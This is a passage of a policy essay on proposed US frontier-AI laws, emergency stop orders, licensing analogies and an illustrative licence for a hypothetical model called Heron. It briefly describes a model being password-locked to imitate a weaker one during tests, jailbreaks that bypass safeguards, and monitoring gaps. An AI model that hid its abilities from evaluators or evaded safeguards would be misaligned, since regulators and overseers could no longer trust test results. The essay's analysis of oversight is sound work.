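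The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but it usually has a particular disease and trial results to work with. An assessor might have to compare millions of hours of saved office work with a small chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic. Honest assessors could easily disagree, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

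Some of the bill's safeguards discourage assessors from being lenient. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to be too dangerous, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether assessors were still independent of the industry. But the bill would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it also gives them one less reason to be careful.

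Under the bill, a developer that receives a critical assessment report has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about the recommended fixes. Surprisingly, it doesn't have to make those fixes unless the under secretary's regulations require it. If the danger is imminent, though, the assessors must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

### Switching a model off

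The commerce secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model, including its development or use inside the company. The bill allows this only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means roughly a present danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The company normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It lapses after 45 days at most. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, which must produce a decision within another 30 days. The secretary bears the burden of justifying the order.

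To continue the emergency action, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. The final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed only after a new review of the facts. The company can challenge it in court. Breaking any emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and people who break one deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years.

This is much better than the letter Anthropic received in June. Anthropic would have known what the department was worried about and what would satisfy it, and the department could have restricted certain uses without shutting the model down. But no court can review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge looking at the evidence. The secretary would also appoint the officer who runs the hearing,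 and only final orders would have to be published.

Fable 5's jailbreak may well not have met the standard. Anthropic's main defence was that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things. The bill covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A government lawyer could argue from this that Congress did not want to excuse a chatbot's faults because other chatbots share them.

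Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is meant to prevent improvised suspensions, but an official might avoid it by giving another reason. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence, and the bill doesn't clearly stop officials from using export law on that ground again.

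The bill handles modified models unusually well. Unless it says otherwise, a stop order also covers any fine-tuned, compressed or merged version of the suspended model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company couldn't escape the order by renaming the model or training a new one to imitate it. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If the weights are already public, an unconnected hobbyist could keep running the model.

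### Three bills in December

By early December 2026, the July bill was no longer the only proposal. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days later, a coalition ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies asked senators to let the government set binding standards and to leave states free to go further. ARI (2026) signed and published the coalition's letter.

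The most recent bills are mostly close to the coalition's position. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors released on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues compare both with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and find that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

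| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a new model needs before release | A published report | No binding federal safety standard to meet | To meet government safety standards | Government approval |
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private organisations |
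| Stronger state laws | Largely overridden | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Lead sponsors | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Trahan (D) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) |

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. Companies would have had one set of rules to follow, but states could not have made up for federal rules that proved too weak. The Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs describing the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

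The MONITOR Act most closely resembles drug approval, because a company would need permission before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act goes further, since government evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release. Even this testing might not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, unless an inspector had noticed that the test environment was insecure. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which would give a victim like Hugging Face a clearer route to compensation.

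The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal with companies that get faster at building stronger models. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would be difficult to enforce, because estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a company near its limit would surely prefer a method that gave a lower estimate.

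Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If AI kept improving at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, it could complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long by the end of those 18 months. The July FRONTIER Act has a similar delay. If officials took the full 180 days to write rules for the outside assessors and licensed the first one the same day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. Regulators need time to recruit people and write sensible rules, but the delay makes the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers much more important, since they could be almost the only new protection for a year and a half.

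None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### What Anthropic has proposed

AI companies have also written proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

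In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a tougher plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

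The waiting period would cover internal use, which approval before release can miss. It could also slow progress considerably. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build, and the company must then wait three months before using it to develop the next. If the company did nothing useful in the meantime, four generations would take three years instead of two. In practice, researchers could carry on with older models, so the delay would be shorter. Deciding which models count as "much stronger" would be hard, since a developer could release a series of small improvements and claim that none qualified.

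### The case against prior approval

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. If complying with a licensing law costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it, but a rival with $50 million spends 40%. The large company might welcome the rules, or even help write them, because they keep competitors out.

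The October draft suggests reading Anthropic's proposals with some suspicion. But regulatory capture is a stronger objection to some parts of the November plan than to others. A power to block training would most affect the companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic. The bills can also spare small companies the heaviest duties, as the July FRONTIER Act does by reserving them for developers that have spent at least $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended this in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

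The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that is wary of new technology rules, takes the opposite view. In its 2023 list of ten principles for AI regulation, it wanted the same rules for firms of all sizes. It also advised governments to regulate performance rather than process, which means telling companies what results to achieve and letting them work out how. Prior approval fits badly with that advice, because officials have to judge a product before they can see how it performs in use. A company might spend months producing the documents that reviewers want without making its model any safer.

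This is good advice for ordinary products. If a chatbot answers tax questions badly, users complain and a regulator can act on real results. The advice is harder to apply to a model that could help someone start an epidemic. The first bad result might be the epidemic itself, so a regulator can't wait to see how the model performs.

Delay is a more serious drawback. If a new model leads the market for six months before a rival overtakes it, a 60-day review takes up a third of that time. Users would also have to wait, including security teams that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Foreign developers who publish their weights would not have to wait, so some customers would switch to models that no American official had tested. A law could reduce these problems by approving most models automatically after a short deadline unless officials objected, much as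 mergers can go ahead after 30 days. Officials would then have to spot the dangerous models in time, using evidence that comes mainly from the developer.

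## Applying the older tools to an AI licence

Some bills before Congress borrow the central idea of drug approval, in which a company must test its product and officials use the results to decide whether to allow its sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether this approach would work for frontier AI. They doubted that the necessary conditions existed yet, but said their objections did not show it was impossible.

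### Three objections to treating a model like a drug

A drug is a particular molecule, so if doctors in Ohio and Oregon both report liver damage from it, the FDA can add their reports together. An AI model is harder to define as a product, because developers, customers and outside programmers can all modify it. A regulator has to decide which versions count as new, and whether a bad result from one version applies to the others.

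The harms are also uncertain. Economists speak of "Knightian uncertainty" when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell thought AI might be worse, because nobody can list all the outcomes. They warned of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen. Before 2008, for example, financial stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

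Finally, the risk can spread beyond the approved product. A drug that fails its trials goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, replied with a detailed proposal based on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model above a compute threshold. It would then agree with the regulator on safety requirements and on tests for each. A model that passed would get one document stating how the company may deploy it and another listing the company's continuing duties, including periodic tests, notice of some later fine-tuning, reports of incidents and near misses, and inspections. The certificate would not need regular renewal, but the regulator could suspend or revoke it.

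This partly answers the objection about defining the product. A licence can name one exact set of weights, and a regulator can judge later changes by their effect on the safety case, as the nuclear industry does. That doesn't help when the person making the change has no licence. It is also unclear which models should need a licence. Salvador relied on the compute threshold to keep the number of licensed models manageable, but rated the threshold's declining usefulness among the hardest problems. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that nearly every major AI regulation assumed larger training runs were the main source of new abilities. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations suggests that the warning was right.

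The objection about uncertainty has held up best. The FAA limits a commercial rocket launch to 0.0001 expected casualties, or one per 10,000 launches. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Salvador suggested that a regulator might not need one, and could instead make developers reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. But two years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) reported that test scores were still hard to translate into a level of risk.

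Uncertainty is a weaker objection to checks after release than to approval itself. Officials who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe can still measure whether a model completes attacks it used to fail. If nobody can foresee all the dangers, being able to reopen decisions also matters more.

Enforcement remains a serious problem. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. Salvador thought that secret training, at least, would be easy to detect, partly because large data centres had to report their computing capacity to the government, but that requirement came from an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a proposal by OpenAI,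 concludes that most of what such a regime needs does not exist yet, including definitions of thresholds and institutions to assess models.

### An invented licence

Suppose a company gets a licence for a model called Heron. The licence uses AISI's measure of hacking ability, which is based on how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. Heron can complete 25-hour tasks, and the regulator considers 100-hour tasks dangerous, so Heron has fourfold headroom. The model, the licence and the numbers used below to test the licence are all illustrative.

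| Part | What Heron's licence contains |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The exact weights, and test results with the safeguards on and off |
| Conditions | The company runs Heron only on its own computers, monitors for misuse and keeps the weights secure |
| Triggers | A significant update, a rise towards 100 hours, a serious bypass of the safeguards, or a theft |
| Detection | Scheduled tests, inspections and reports from staff and outsiders |
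| Reopening power | The regulator can review the licence after any trigger, whoever caused it |
| Remedies | Limits on a function or group of customers, then suspension, then revocation |

### The developer updates Heron

Retraining Heron to write better software might also improve its hacking, so the licence needs change control. The company could simply record a minor change, such as a new style of greeting, but it would need approval before releasing an update that might noticeably improve Heron's hacking or weaken its safeguards.

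Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar test in its *Advanced AI Framework*. A developer would have to publish new documentation when it released a model that was "materially more capable" in a dangerous field than any it had deployed before, or that had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. This test covers both ability and access, but Heron could still change gradually, as artificial hips did, through updates that are each too small to trigger it. Ten updates that each improved its hacking by 15% would make it about four times as capable (1.15^10) and use up the headroom. The licence should therefore compare each update with the version the regulator tested.

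Change control fails if the company tests one model and sells another. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Salvador notes that a developer could similarly "password-lock" a model, so that it imitates a weaker one unless the user enters a password. A regulator can compute a short code from Heron's weights that changes if the weights do, but this helps only if inspectors can check the weights on the computers that serve customers. An employee exposed Volkswagen's deception by defying instructions and telling regulators, which is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

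### An outsider builds a better tool

Next, an outside programmer publishes free software that helps Heron plan long attacks and correct its own mistakes. Change control doesn't apply, because the company has changed nothing and the programmer has no licence. The regulator needs surveillance, as drug regulators do for side effects that appear only after approval.

Under Salvador's proposal, the regulator and the company would periodically retest the model with the best tools then available. A licence would have to require this, because companies often don't plan for it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

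The schedule depends on how fast the model's ability is growing. Suppose updates and new tools together double the length of task Heron can complete every three months. It reaches 50 hours after three months and 100 after six. If a test takes one month and the response another half month, the company has to start testing within 4.5 months:

latest start = doubling time × log₂(headroom) − testing time − response time = 3 × 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 4.5 months

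By then, Heron can complete 71-hour tasks. If the company waited six months, it would start the test on the day Heron reached the threshold and finish responding six weeks later, when Heron could complete 141-hour tasks. With AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the company would have to start within about 7.9 months. But if the original test had underestimated Heron's ability by half, Heron would have been only a factor of two below the threshold. With a three-month doubling time, the company would then have to start within six weeks.

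The trend may not be steady, because one good tool could take Heron from 25 hours to 100 in a day. The licence should therefore also require a quick test when a powerful new tool becomes popular. Even then, testing would find only the dangers that someone had thought to test for. Some respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI security, were concerned that finding unexpected abilities could be much harder than confirming suspected ones.

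If the new tool does make Heron dangerous, the regulator could order the company to limit long automated sessions for customers it hasn't verified. The company may struggle to enforce a narrower ban on the tool, because the tool's requests can look like ordinary programming.

### Someone bypasses the safeguards

Suppose a customer then finds a prompt that makes Heron write working attack code. Stop-and-report rules fit this case best. The company would have to tell the regulator within, say, 24 hours of having good reason to believe the bypass was serious. The licence would have to define "serious" with a specific test, to avoid a dispute like the one over EcoHealth's grant.

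The company should not always have to stop the whole model. Suppose regulators screen 1,000 changes across the industry, including updates, new tools and newly discovered bypasses. Twenty of these changes are hazardous. The screen catches 90% of the hazardous changes, but it also flags 10% of the harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
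| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flagged changes, or about 16%, are hazardous. The screen is fairly accurate, but harmless changes are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If every flag automatically took a model offline for a week, the industry would lose 98 weeks of service to false alarms.

A graded response works better. The company first blocks the affected function, or goes back to the previous version, while testers run a second, closer test. Suppose this test catches 17 of the 18 hazardous changes and wrongly flags 10 of the 98 harmless ones. Of the 27 changes flagged, 63% are then hazardous, which makes a suspension much easier to justify. The second test has to differ from the first, or it may repeat the same mistakes.

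False alarms can also lead to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and cites estimates that delays to such drugs kill thousands of people a year. Similarly, suspending Heron could stop hospitals from using it to find weaknesses in their own networks. But the first response should depend on the possible harm. A 16% chance that Heron will help someone start an epidemic is a good reason to block its answers on virology immediately while leaving the rest of the model online, which the Fable 5 order did not do.

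Stop-and-report rules fail when the person who finds the bypass doesn't report it. A criminal would rather use or sell it. The company can look for signs of this in its records, but a careful attacker could spread the work over many accounts.

### Someone publishes or steals the weights

Now suppose the company puts Heron's weights online, or a thief copies them. The regulator can revoke the licence that day, and the company must stop serving Heron. People who already have a copy can keep using it, because they don't need the company's computers. The regulator could also forbid American cloud companies from hosting Heron, but that wouldn't affect copies on private or foreign machines.

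Inspectors can sometimes recover a dangerous physical product before it does more harm. In 1937, an American company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a poison used in antifreeze. It killed more than 100 people. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. Deleting one copy of Heron's weights would not remove the danger in the same way, because anyone with another copy could still use it and make more.

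In 1906 Congress gave the government power over drugs already on sale, but it didn't require a safety review before sale until 1938. An AI law could develop in the same order for models that stay on the developer's computers, because the government can still stop the developer from running them. It can't stop everyone who has downloaded a model's published weights, so for those models the review has to come before release.

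That review must also be stricter than one for a model on the company's own computers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the standard for releasing one may be prohibitively high. Reviewers should test Heron with its safeguards removed and after fine-tuning it for hacking, since some users will do both. They must also allow for future tools. If better tools alone doubled Heron's ability every year, its fourfold headroom would last two years, and then the regulator could do little about the copies already released.

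As a compromise, a company could run a model on its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. Testers would learn how people misuse it while the company could still switch it off. Software makers could also use the time to fix security flaws in their products. The delay would help less against biological threats, because vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to prepare.

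Review before release doesn't prevent theft, since a thief could take the weights as soon as training ends. The security conditions therefore have to apply earlier, and Salvador would make them part of the permission to train. Anthropic would require developers to report stolen weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. This improves on the state laws, which require a report only after a death or injury. But 15 days is a long time when a thief could copy the weights in hours. An earlier warning would give possible victims more time to prepare, though it would not recover the weights.

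### Who has to prove what

After a trigger, either the company must show that Heron is still safe enough, or the government must show that it isn't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would put much of the work on developers, at least before training. They would start by notifying the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further for developers that refuse to register their practices with a public authority. If someone reported a harm, such a developer would have to prove its model had not caused it.

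A good reason to put the burden on the company is that it has the weights, the usage records and the staff who understand the model. But proving that something didn't happen can be nearly impossible. If a hospital's network fails in an attack and someone blames Heron, the company may be unable to show that no customer used the model in the attack, especially if it deletes conversations to protect privacy.

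Anthropic's framework, by contrast, includes an option under which an agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It would need a specific violation, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and might have to ask a court for the remedy. This would protect companies from arbitrary officials. But if the evaluator missed a danger that the agency's own staff had found, the agency might have to wait.

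The false-alarm figures suggest that the burden of proof should depend on the stage. If the government always had to show that a change was more likely than not to be hazardous, it could never act on the first screen alone, because only 16% of the flagged changes are hazardous. It could act after the second test, when the share is 63%. A reasonable rule would let the regulator impose a short, narrow restriction when it has a well-founded suspicion. Meanwhile, the company would have to hand over its records and run the agreed tests. The restriction would stay if the company refused, but if it cooperated, the regulator would have to justify any longer suspension to a judge.

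The licence should also state what the company is entitled to. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that approval rules for AI would probably survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. But they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, and they warn that agency procedures may be too slow for AI. Heron's licence could give the company a right to sell the tested version until a trigger occurs, with no automatic right to sell later versions. It could also bar the company from using a disputed function while it appeals, whereas Makena's maker was allowed to keep selling its drug during its appeal.

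### Companies that would rather not know

All of these rules depend on companies looking for danger, but a duty to report what they find can discourage them from looking. Polinsky and Shavell (2006) analyse this problem with an economic model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A rule that forces companies to disclose what they know helps customers, but companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results.

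Suppose Heron's maker is considering an extra safety test that costs $1 million. The test has a 90% chance of a clean result, which would bring in $3 million of extra profit from cautious customers. It has a 10% chance of finding a hazard, and reporting the hazard would cost the company $50 million. If the company can stay silent about a hazard, it gains $1.7 million on average by running the test. If it has to report, it loses $3.3 million on average, and a company that cares only about profit won't run the test.

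In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this difference between the two rules disappears if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. Such a rule might help with ordinary AI accidents, but it works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay for an epidemic that costs more than the company is worth.

A simpler answer is to make the tests compulsory. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that reporting rules specify which abilities developers must report and which tests they must run to find them. A reluctant company could still run the tests badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways, such as putting little effort into them, giving outside testers a weaker version or leaving out important results. Salvador suggests that the regulator repeat a sample of the tests without telling the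 company in advance which ones.

Companies can also avoid leaving evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing. Heron's licence should therefore require written records of all safety tests, including tests that found nothing. *Deviant Machines* (2026) argues that a reporting system should count the cases that developers contained as well as those that did harm. The paper also points out that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two of the incidents the company reported, so even a company willing to report incidents can miss many of them.

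A penalty for hiding a danger helps only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the cost of reporting. If reporting costs Heron's maker $50 million and hiding the danger has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $250 million. If a prompt report instead leads to a narrow restriction that costs $5 million, a penalty just above $25 million is enough. A graded response therefore lowers the cost of reporting as well as reducing the damage from false alarms. An unpredictable response discourages reporting. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that, after the government's improvised restrictions in June, executives who discover a dangerous biological ability in their next model "might think twice" about telling officials.
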